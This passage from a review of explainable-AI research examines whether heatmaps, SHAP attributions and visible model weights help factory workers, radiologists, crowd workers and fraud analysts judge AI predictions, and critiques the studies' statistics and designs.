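A likely reason is that a worker who sees only a low score knows to look for a defect but not where. Someone who searches a crowded board for a few seconds and finds nothing may decide that the AI is wrong. A heatmap narrows the search to one or two places.

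Senoner and colleagues repeated the task in July 2021 with lay people from Mechanical Turk and added an arm without AI. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The final sample of 430 people was only half of those who started, but the heatmap's benefit remained significant when the team included the people it had excluded for running out of time or not doing the task properly.

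The lay people gained 6.3 points from the heatmap, almost as much as the factory workers' 7.7. Senoner and colleagues argue that explanations help experts check the AI against their knowledge of the field. The lay people had no such knowledge, but they had a photograph of a faultless board, and anyone can compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on that photograph.

### What an anomaly heatmap measures

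The factory's AI used only 200 other photographs of faultless boards, and scored each new board by how closely it resembled them. An anomaly heatmap colours each pixel by how much it differs from a faultless board, so a bright patch marks a place where something may be wrong.

An attribution of a classifier's output shows what raised or lowered the score, which may not be where the defect is. Suppose a classifier had learned that boards from one supplier often fail. A faithful heatmap might highlight the supplier's logo. That would help someone auditing the model, but an inspector following it would look in the wrong place.

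Anomaly heatmaps can also help when the score is wrong. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as sources of error. A worker who sees that the bright patch is only dust can approve the board despite a low score. A small defect may also stand out on the map even if it barely changes the score for the whole board.

Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, because the score is the same in both arms. But it does give the worker new information by showing where the suspected defect is. A plain arrow might have worked just as well, but no arm of the experiment tested one. The experiment therefore shows that knowing where to look helps workers, but not that they benefited from understanding how the AI reached its score.

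### Lung lesions on chest X-rays

The second experiment ran online in February and March 2024. The 113 radiologists, all based in the United States, judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. The AI was a convolutional network, and the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, so they were attributions of a classifier's output.

Balanced accuracy averaged 79.1% in the AI-only arm and 83.8% with heatmaps, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, since radiologists in both arms detected 90.4% of the lesions. The published averages imply that radiologists in the AI-only arm reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 X-rays without one, compared with about 10 for those with heatmaps.

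In both experiments, the AI was wrong on five pictures, with two misses and three false alarms. The table shows how often participants made the right choice about the AI's predictions. The numbers in brackets are how many pictures this implies for an average participant.

| | Workers, AI-only arm | Workers, heatmaps | Radiologists, AI-only arm | Radiologists, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% (182.3 of 195) | 98.6% (192.3 of 195) | 72.4% (32.6 of 45) | 82.1% (36.9 of 45) |
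| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% (4.3 of 5) | 96.9% (4.8 of 5) | 57.7% (2.9 of 5) | 50.8% (2.5 of 5) |
| Correct decisions | 186.6 of 200 | 197.1 of 200 | 35.5 of 50 | 39.5 of 50 |

Radiologists with heatmaps accepted about 4.4 more of the AI's 45 correct predictions and overruled about 0.3 fewer of its five mistakes, for a net gain of about four correct decisions across the 50 pictures. The gain was large because the AI was usually right. If radiologists kept accepting correct predictions and overruling mistakes at the same rates, heatmaps would increase the number of correct decisions unless the AI was wrong more than 58% of the time.

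But these figures are weak evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. Agreement with the AI rose by 9.7 points when it was right and by 6.9 points when it was wrong, so the radiologists may have followed it more often whether or not it was right. Senoner and colleagues do not report a significance test for the rise in agreement with wrong predictions, so that rise could be due to chance.

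Heatmaps brought the factory workers closer to appropriate reliance, because the workers accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and rejected more of its wrong ones. But about ten of their 10.5 additional correct decisions came from accepting correct predictions, because the AI made few mistakes for them to catch.

If the radiologists had accepted every prediction, they would have made 45 correct decisions, more than they made with heatmaps. They would also have missed two of the seven lesions, whereas the average radiologist missed fewer than one. The total number of correct decisions is a poor guide to which approach is better for patients, because a missed lesion can delay cancer treatment, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

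In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with hospital clinicians, heatmaps from the standard model added only 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians trusted the AI less because they also saw heatmaps from a biased model. This is possible, but 1.5 points is within the confidence interval for the radiologists, so the two results may not really differ.

### How well heatmaps locate disease on X-rays

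The radiologists might have found more lesions if the heatmaps had located them more accurately. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), which introduced the CheXlocalize benchmark, Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten conditions. These included lung lesions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods did consistently worse than the radiologists.

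Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes. This matters for lung lesions, which are often small enough to overlook. Grad-CAM's maps also tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident, so a radiologist is likely to get the least reliable maps for the cases where the network is least certain.

Senoner and colleagues took the network for their radiologists' experiment from the benchmark study and used Grad-CAM to explain it. They cite the benchmark as evidence that Grad-CAM is among the best methods for locating disease. This is consistent with Grad-CAM's poor results, since a leading method can still be much worse than a radiologist.

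They also compared Grad-CAM with two other attribution methods on the eight X-rays where the AI suspected a lesion. Grad-CAM's heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from one method and 0.63 with those from the other, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that other methods lead to similar results, but no radiologist used the other heatmaps, and similar maps can share the same errors.

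Researchers have since used CheXlocalize to test other designs. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, describes a network whose patch scores serve as the heatmap, as in BagNet. The paper compares these heatmaps with three methods from the Grad-CAM family, mainly by how often they hit the diseased area and how much they overlap with it. Readers can't tell from these measures whether a bad map comes from a faulty saliency method or from a network that actually used the wrong part of the X-ray.

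Clinicians' ratings can give a more favourable impression. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps of chest X-rays and found that 95% fully or partly matched where they expected the abnormality. But the review included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly, and a blurry highlighted area can partly match a small lesion while covering a lot of healthy lung. The paper describes Grad-CAM's localisation as coarse.

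An inaccurate map can do harm even when people need help finding something, as a weak model's heatmaps did in Rainey and colleagues' study of radiographers.

### Limits of the two experiments

Each experiment used only five pictures to test how people respond to AI errors, and every participant saw the same five. Adding participants makes the averages for those five more precise, but five other errors might have produced a different result. This is a particular problem for the factory workers' improvement in overruling errors, which amounts to half a board per worker.

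Senoner and colleagues used one-sided tests for how often people accepted or overruled predictions. A one-sided test looks for a difference only in the expected direction, which halves the P-value when the result goes that way. Doubling the factory P-values gives 0.022 for accepting right predictions and 0.014 for overruling wrong ones, which are still significant, so the conclusions do not change. The confidence intervals for balanced accuracy allow for differences in both directions.

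Neither the factory experiment nor the radiology experiment had an arm without AI, so we don't know whether the AI helped either group. Results from laypeople who did the factory task suggest that it would help with circuit boards. We have no such evidence for the X-rays, and radiologists in the AI-only arm scored below the AI itself.

In the factory experiment, the team excluded six of the 28 workers in the AI-only arm, five of them for running out of time, but only two of the 28 with heatmaps. The heatmap's benefit was 8.1 points with all 56 workers included, so the exclusions did not create it. For the radiologists, the benefit ranged from 4.0 to 5.3 points depending on the exclusion rules, and the lowest figure was just short of statistical significance.

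Defects and lesions also appeared more often than in ordinary work, in 14% of pictures. Senoner and colleagues think this had little effect on the results because both groups saw the same pictures. That makes the comparison within the experiment fair, but heatmaps might be more or less useful to people who rarely see a defect.

Independent replication would also be valuable because of the authors' commercial ties. One of them received funding from Siemens, and the published article lists EthonAI, a Zurich company, as a present address. According to the article, the funders had no control over the research, and preregistration limited the team's freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

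### Chess moves and similar species

Müller suggests that saliency maps can provide exactly what people need when the main task is to locate something. Her review describes an experiment by Puri and colleagues (2019) in which experienced chess players chose moves using saliency maps of the board. One kind of map improved their choices, but two others made them worse.

A chess player can see every piece but has to work out which ones matter for the next move. A map that highlights the right pieces reduces the number of moves to consider. It may also reveal part of the answer if it explains a move that a strong chess program has already chosen. When a map left out something important, players could miss it, which may explain why the other two kinds of map did harm.

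Saliency maps have also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. In experiments by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), learners saw maps as feedback during training. According to Müller, those who trained with maps were more accurate in a later test. The maps could show learners which part of an animal or plant distinguishes it from a similar species, and they could look for that part in new pictures.

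A learner who gets the correct answer as feedback only has to work out what to look for next time, whereas the people in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had to judge whether a dog label was right. Using saliency maps this way avoids over-reliance as long as the teacher's labels are correct and the maps highlight features that distinguish the species.

Saliency maps do not always help, even when the task requires finding something. Müller also describes a 2023 study by Richard and colleagues in which the maps did not make experts more accurate at classifying sonar images of mines. The factory workers had two advantages that are often missing in other tasks. Their heatmaps marked differences from a faultless board, and they could check each difference against a photograph of such a board. Radiologists have no single reference picture like this because healthy lungs vary from patient to patient.

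## Lay people judging incomes and reoffending from tables of features

The heatmaps that helped factory workers showed them where to look on a crowded circuit board. People reading a table of eight labelled facts don't have to search it, so an attribution can only help them by showing how the model weighed the facts. Between 2018 and 2025, several teams tested whether this helped lay people with tasks such as predicting incomes, reoffending and apartment prices. Attributions and visible model weights seldom improved decisions. The most favourable result came from a task that people felt they already knew something about.

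### Incomes from census records

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared attributions with a much simpler display, the model's confidence in its prediction. Mechanical Turk workers saw eight facts about a person from 1994 census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and, if it differed from theirs, chose between the two. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

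The researchers gave the workers some of the background an expert would have. Beside each fact, they showed how many out of ten people with that attribute earned over $50,000, which was five for executives and managers. They also gave workers 20 practice cases with feedback. Workers then judged 40 cases, which the researchers selected so that the AI's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The AI was right on 75% of these cases, and workers on their own were right on about 65%.

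The confidence display was a sentence stating how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. The attribution display was a SHAP bar chart, with orange bars for facts pointing to a high income and blue bars for facts pointing to a low one.

The confidence experiment had 72 participants in eight groups. Some groups saw the AI's prediction, while others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. People who saw confidence scores chose the AI's answer more often (p = 0.035), mainly when its confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see the scores relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence.

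Only nine people saw the bar chart. Zhang and colleagues compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen confidence scores and nine from that experiment's AI-only arm.

| Compared with the AI-only arm | Confidence score | SHAP bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer after disagreeing | More often (p = 0.011) | No clear change (p = 0.66) |
| Following the AI more when it was more confident | Yes | No sign of it |
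| Final answers that matched the AI's | No significant change | No significant change |
| Final accuracy | No significant change | No significant change, slightly lower |

With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the bar chart. The researchers also recruited the bar-chart group separately rather than assigning people to it at random, so it may have differed from the other groups. There is better evidence that the chart did not have the same effect as the confidence score, since people switched significantly less often with the chart than with the score (p < 0.001).

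In principle, readers can judge the model's confidence from the chart, because confidence is low when the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out. Suppose the orange bars add up to 10 units and the blue bars to 9, and being married accounts for 6 of the orange units. The model predicts a high income by a narrow margin, but a reader sees one long bar with a sensible reason beside it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning judge the prediction by the top bars instead of adding them all up. Marital status was the main reason for a high income in both of their examples of low-confidence predictions. They did not ask participants how they read the chart, so this remains a guess.

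Even the confidence score did not make final answers more accurate. When the score was high, people usually agreed with the AI already, so there were few answers to correct. When it was low, the cases were hard for people too, and their answers were no better than the AI's.

A larger experiment also found no clear benefit from explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) compared people predicting income and reoffending without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. Their paper, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, reports statistics that imply about 300 participants. Fok and Weld's review, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), classes the explanations as feature importance. The AI's predictions tended to improve accuracy, but the experiment found no conclusive evidence that explanations made a difference.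 People had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change it. Explanations also did not make people more confident than the prediction alone did.

### Reoffending and forest cover

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested whether the value of an explanation depends on what people know. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about trees.

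Each participant judged 32 cases, some where the model was confident and some where it was not. As in the income experiment, people answered before and after seeing the model's prediction. An AI-only arm saw nothing else, and four other arms each had a different explanation:

- Feature importance ranks the features by how much they matter to the model overall.
- Feature contribution scores the features for one prediction, and is the only true feature attribution among the four.
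- Nearest neighbours are similar past cases with known outcomes.
- Counterfactuals describe changes to the case that would reverse the prediction.

According to Wang and Yin, a useful explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and help them calibrate their trust in it, which is close to appropriate reliance.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, feature contribution passed more of these tests for reoffending than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although people often explain their own decisions in a similar way. For forest cover, many explanations passed none of the three tests. Wang and Yin added a third experiment in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022) and found that feature contribution kept its advantage on familiar tasks when the model was more complex.

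This is the best evidence in favour of attributions for lay people working with tables, and the groups were far larger than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. However, the tests did not measure final accuracy, so passing more of them than the other explanations did does not show that attributions improve it. The role of prior knowledge is also less certain than it looks, because the two tasks differ in their features, models and difficulty as well as in how familiar they are. People who say they know about reoffending may also have opinions rather than accurate knowledge. Testing people with different levels of training on the same task would separate the effect of knowledge from these other factors.

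### Apartment prices and visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers in total. The workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The explanations shown were the model's own weights, which are the same for every apartment and faithful by definition, not the output of a method such as LIME or SHAP that explains a model after training.

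One version of the model used only two of the eight facts in the table:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

The other version used all eight features. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, as in an AI-only arm. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so the groups differed only in what they knew about the model.

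The results are still relevant to attributions, because in a linear model a feature's weight times its value is its contribution in dollars. A Shapley value is calculated in almost the same way, but uses the feature's difference from its average instead of its value. However, people might read a chart of contributions differently from a list of weights, and these experiments did not compare the two.

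In the first experiment, 1,250 people, including a group who had no model, judged 12 apartments. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions, while people who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse even than those who saw no weights.

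Helping people predict the model's output did not help them use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw a two-feature model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without weights (p = 0.5). All groups with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its predictions.

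The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model valued it at $1.19 million although it had sold for $649,000. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for bathrooms. For this apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but a later analysis found that people who saw the weights made less accurate estimates.

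The second experiment had 750 new participants and used prices divided by ten to make them more typical of the United States. Seeing the weights again made people less likely to correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

### Why seeing the weights hid the error

Someone who knows the two weights can use the number of bathrooms and the floor area to work out that the model will price the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.5 million, so the prediction matches what they expected. This calculation doesn't involve comparing bathrooms with bedrooms, which means it gives them no reason to notice that the combination is odd. People without the weights tended to guess that the model would predict a lower price, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout. The actual prediction was then more likely to surprise them.

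Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload, in which people busy with the weights overlook the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number already in mind. When people estimated the price, the screen still showed their guesses of the model's output, and those guesses were higher among people who knew the weights.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured weight of advice,

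$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised estimate and $m$ is the model's prediction. A score of 0 means ignoring the model and 1 means adopting its prediction. The score did not differ significantly between people who saw two weights and people who saw an eight-feature model without weights. Visible weights also no longer made people worse at correcting the unusual prices. Looking at each apartment without the model may have helped them notice the strange layouts, but this design also removed the guesses that could have acted as anchors.

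The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two causes better. Participants did not have to guess the model's output, so such guesses could not anchor them. Visible weights still made people less likely to correct the model's prices for two unusual apartments (p < 0.001 for both). Half the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to move further from the model's prices, and visible weights no longer had a significant effect.

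The harm can therefore occur without anchoring on earlier guesses. The results fit information overload but do not prove it, because the warning would also help if the weights had instead made the price look well justified. Either way, pointing out an unusual input worked better than showing how the model used it. The experiments covered only one kind of model and apartments in one neighbourhood, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

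### Predicting which students will drop out

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found strong signs that many people do not study AI explanations closely, a question the apartment experiments did not settle. They analysed responses from 283 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant predicted whether 15 students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out, using records such as grades, credits and debts. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again.

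One group saw no explanation, while the others saw how much each fact mattered as red and green highlights in the table, a bar chart, or a written description. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestion. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so accepting every suggestion would have been slightly more accurate.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people changed their minds 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

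In the team's statistical model, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with written descriptions as with no explanation. Highlights had no significant effect. The estimates for charts and text are very imprecise, with confidence intervals from about 1.2 to 20.7 and from 2.0 to 21.7. They may also reflect something other than the explanations, because the groups came from different rounds of data collection. The team decided the AI's suggestions in advance in the earlier round, which included the no-explanation and highlight groups, but used a trained model and SHAP in the later round, which included the chart and text groups.

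Higher switching rates did not mean better judgement. Among people without AI experience, those who read the written descriptions switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. Among people with AI experience, those who saw bar charts switched less often when the AI was right (53.0%) than when it was wrong (59.0%). The team reports these breakdowns without significance tests, and some of the groups are small.

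The clearest sign of inattention came from a test in the second round. The explanation for one student contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check did not follow it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on their second decision in nearly 45% of all cases.

Spillner and colleagues concede that the instruction was too easy to miss, because it was in the explanation for the easiest student, where every participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. Some people may also have noticed it but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The test therefore doesn't show that 87% ignored explanations throughout. People took about twice as long over the second decision when the AI disagreed with them, which suggests that they paid more attention when they had a reason to.

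Careful reading might not have helped much. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The slow decisions probably included more students who were hard to judge, so the difference does not mean that reading did harm.

### Accepting or rejecting loan applications

In the other 2025 study, attributions made people less willing to follow the AI. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied predictive process monitoring, which forecasts how an ongoing business process will end. The 179 participants were students, researchers and people from Prolific. Each judged four loan applications, and the AI was right about two of them. Participants answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation.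 About 60 people saw LIME attributions, and the rest saw if-then rules or counterfactuals.

After seeing LIME attributions, people agreed with 0.27 fewer of the four predictions on average (p = 0.025). They made about 0.2 more correct decisions, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). These averages imply that people followed about 1.35 of the two wrong predictions instead of 1.58, while their agreement with the right ones hardly changed. This would be an improvement in reliance if it held up in a larger experiment.

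As in the husky experiment, however, no group answered twice without seeing an explanation, so being asked again may have caused part of the drop in agreement. The researchers also told some participants that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw predictions from the same model. The drop in agreement was significant only among those told 63%.

Counterfactuals produced the only significant gain in correct decisions, 0.31 out of four (p = 0.002), although participants rated them the least satisfying explanation. But some of the published averages do not fit the experiment as Chae and colleagues describe it. One counterfactual group reportedly agreed with an average of 3.48 of the four predictions and made 2.84 correct decisions. Because two of the predictions were right and two were wrong, a group with that level of agreement could average at most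 2.52 correct decisions. The gain from counterfactuals therefore needs checking, as does the calculation for LIME, which relies on the same table of results.

### Do lay people know enough to judge the weights?

One objection to all these experiments is that they tested the wrong people. Most people don't know how strongly the slope of a hillside should count towards a prediction of spruce, so they can't tell whether the bar for slope is too long. Wang and Yin's results support this objection, since many explanations failed every test on forest cover.

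Lack of knowledge explains the apartment results less well. People lowered their estimates after seeing the red warning that the layout was unusual, though it contained no information about property prices. They already knew enough to doubt the price but had not applied that knowledge. The people predicting student dropout also had some ability, since they were right nearly two thirds of the time without AI.

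Knowing the usual effect of a feature may also help less than the objection implies. In the income experiment, the numbers beside each fact let people check whether a bar made sense. But a model can give every fact a sensible weight and still wrongly predict a high income for a married executive who earns little. To catch that error, people need information about that person that the model lacks.

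Zhang and colleagues partly tested this by giving half the participants in their confidence experiment a model that did not use marital status. These participants knew the model lacked this information and could see it in the table, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate relative to the AI's. Marital status added little, since the model was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it. Nobody in that experiment saw attributions.

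Ordinary knowledge can mislead people in an artificial task. Chae and colleagues added invented details, including applicants' incomes and credit scores, to real loan records and generated half of the values at random. Someone who knows that lenders care about credit scores could have trusted a score unrelated to the outcome. Studies of professionals who use SHAP on real cases, such as fraud analysts and clinicians, are therefore a better test of whether expertise makes attributions useful.

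## Fraud analysts reviewing transactions

Attributions have not clearly improved fraud analysts' decisions so far, even though analysts should be better than lay people at judging whether an attribution makes sense, because they look at the same kinds of transaction data every day. The evidence on professionals comes from two experiments with the same three analysts and from a 2026 audit in which five of the 37 participants were professionals.

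Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe how fraud analysts work at a large online retailer. A model scores every transaction's risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves transactions that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, plus some that the retailer's rules flag. They see the addresses, the items, the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They approve or decline the transaction, typically in about a minute, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

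Experiments with fraud analysts are a stronger test than asking crowd workers to guess incomes, because the participants do the task for a living, the transactions and the model are real, and the cases are ones where the model is unsure and a human might help. But the analysts reviewed past transactions, so their mistakes cost nobody any money.

### A first test with students

The earliest of these studies, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), tested whether SHAP helps people tell a model's correct alerts from its false alarms. Checking alerts is part of jobs such as fraud detection and medical diagnosis, but none of the 159 participants were fraud analysts. Most were students with some knowledge of machine learning.

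In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw profiles of ten people whom a model had classified as earning over $50,000 a year. They used five facts about each person and the model's confidence score to judge whether the classification was right, then judged again with a SHAP chart. Accuracy was 59% without the chart and 61% with it (p = 0.346). A further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is better evidence of little or no effect than a nonsignificant result alone. But that test covered only ten cases and treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only about 100 people.

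The second experiment had 57 participants and used 13 facts about school pupils to predict whether they would pass mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort, but it changed the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people with the SHAP chart mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 without it. The chart drew attention to a fact that most people would otherwise have ignored.

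### Three analysts, three kinds of attribution

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first of the two experiments with professionals. Three experienced analysts reviewed transactions from November 2019, all with scores in the range that normally goes to human review. The researchers selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well (the AI-only arm), and finally with the score and an attribution. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each display listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

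| | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score (AI-only arm) | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

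The score made analysts faster but less accurate. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because Jesus and colleagues set their threshold at 0.10. Attributions seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The team chose sample sizes to detect differences of about 15 points, so smaller effects could easily have gone undetected.

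Accuracy was low in every arm, considering that approving every transaction would have scored about 50%. The published rates imply that the analysts approved at least roughly three quarters of the transactions. That would be reasonable in their normal work, where far fewer than half of the transactions are fraudulent, but in the experiment it meant missing most of the fraud.

The three methods also explained the same score with different features. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their top six features, and even SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53.0%. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, and one appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. Analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide quickly. They rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were less accurate with it than with the other two methods.

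### Counting money instead of errors

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious, but approving a fraudulent $1,000 order costs a retailer more than declining a legitimate $20 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several researchers from the 2021 study, therefore repeated the experiment with a measure called percent dollar regret (PDR). It is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

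$$\text{PDR}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{declined}}+\alpha\,V_{\text{fraud}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{declined}}$ is the value of the legitimate orders that analysts declined, $V_{\text{fraud}}$ is the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate orders. A declined customer abandons the purchase with probability $\beta$ and stops shopping with the retailer with probability $\delta$, in which case the retailer loses future orders worth $\lambda$ times the current one. The weight $\alpha$ covers the lost goods, the card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

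Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 3. Declining a legitimate $100 order then costs an expected $80 in lost sales, $50 now and $30 later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

The researchers also restored the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate transactions, and used 500 transactions per arm. In two new arms, analysts saw fake attributions, made either from random features or from irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. The same three analysts took part but saw only transactions new to them.

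| | Revenue lost (PDR) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score (AI-only arm) | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
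| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that either the score or the attributions reduced losses. Random features did about as well as the genuine attributions. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest losses, so the choice of measure matters. Even its accuracy was below the 85% that analysts would have reached by approving every transaction.

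Analysts caught roughly eight fewer frauds with attributions than with the score alone. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, so the difference may be due to chance.

In the new results, analysts were more accurate with the score than with data alone, the reverse of the earlier finding, and adding attributions no longer seemed to improve accuracy. Analysts again decided faster with the score, but the researchers added a time penalty for every escalation, so part of the time saved may reflect fewer escalations. Decisions took longer with attributions than with the score alone. Practice can't explain the slowdown, because the attributions came last and practice would have made analysts faster.

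Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that unrealistic design choices can produce misleading conclusions. They describe the earlier gain from attributions as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. The two studies therefore disagree less on that point than it seems.

The different share of fraud does not fully explain the reversal either. The score also went from worst to best on balanced accuracy, which gives fraudulent and legitimate transactions equal weight. Calculated from the published rates, balanced accuracy in 2021 was about 60% with data alone, 53% with the score, and between 56% and 60% with attributions. In the later experiment it was about 65% with data alone, 69% with the score, and between 64% and 65% with attributions. The analysts may have behaved differently when fraud was rarer, but with so few analysts and fraud cases, chance could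 also account for much of the change.

### How background data changes a Shapley value

The two experiments used only one version of SHAP, but a Shapley value depends on what the software puts in place of a missing feature. Suppose a model's risk score is 10 points plus one point for every $10 of an order's value, so a $300 order scores 40.

- If a missing order value counts as zero, the model's starting point is 10, and the order value contributes +30.
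- If it counts as the average order of $200, the starting point is 30, and the order value contributes +10.
- If the software fills it in from risky transactions that average $400, the starting point is 50, and the order value contributes −10.

An analyst could therefore see the same $300 as a strong reason for suspicion, a weak one, or a reason to approve. All three answers are correct, because each comes from comparing the order with something different.

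When features are related, marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ. Suppose the order is for a phone, phone orders average $280, and the model ignores the type of item. A marginal Shapley value fills in the missing order value from all transactions, whatever the item, so the item type gets 0 points. A conditional Shapley value fills it in from similar transactions, so learning that the item is a phone raises the expected score from 30 to 38, and then learning the order value raises it to 40. If the order value is learned first, it accounts for the whole increase from 30 to 40. Averaging the two sequences gives the order value 6 points and the item type 4.

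The conditional version reflects a real pattern in the data, but an analyst may wrongly conclude that the model treats phones as a sign of fraud. Exact calculation does not prevent such problems. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) describes classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank features with no influence on a prediction above the most influential ones.

### Eight Shapley definitions compared

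In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published an audit of eight definitions of this kind. The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from a set of real card payments and four public datasets on maternal health, German loan applicants, home equity credit and incomes. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, many of the others knew machine learning well, and 25 of the 37 had used Shapley values before.

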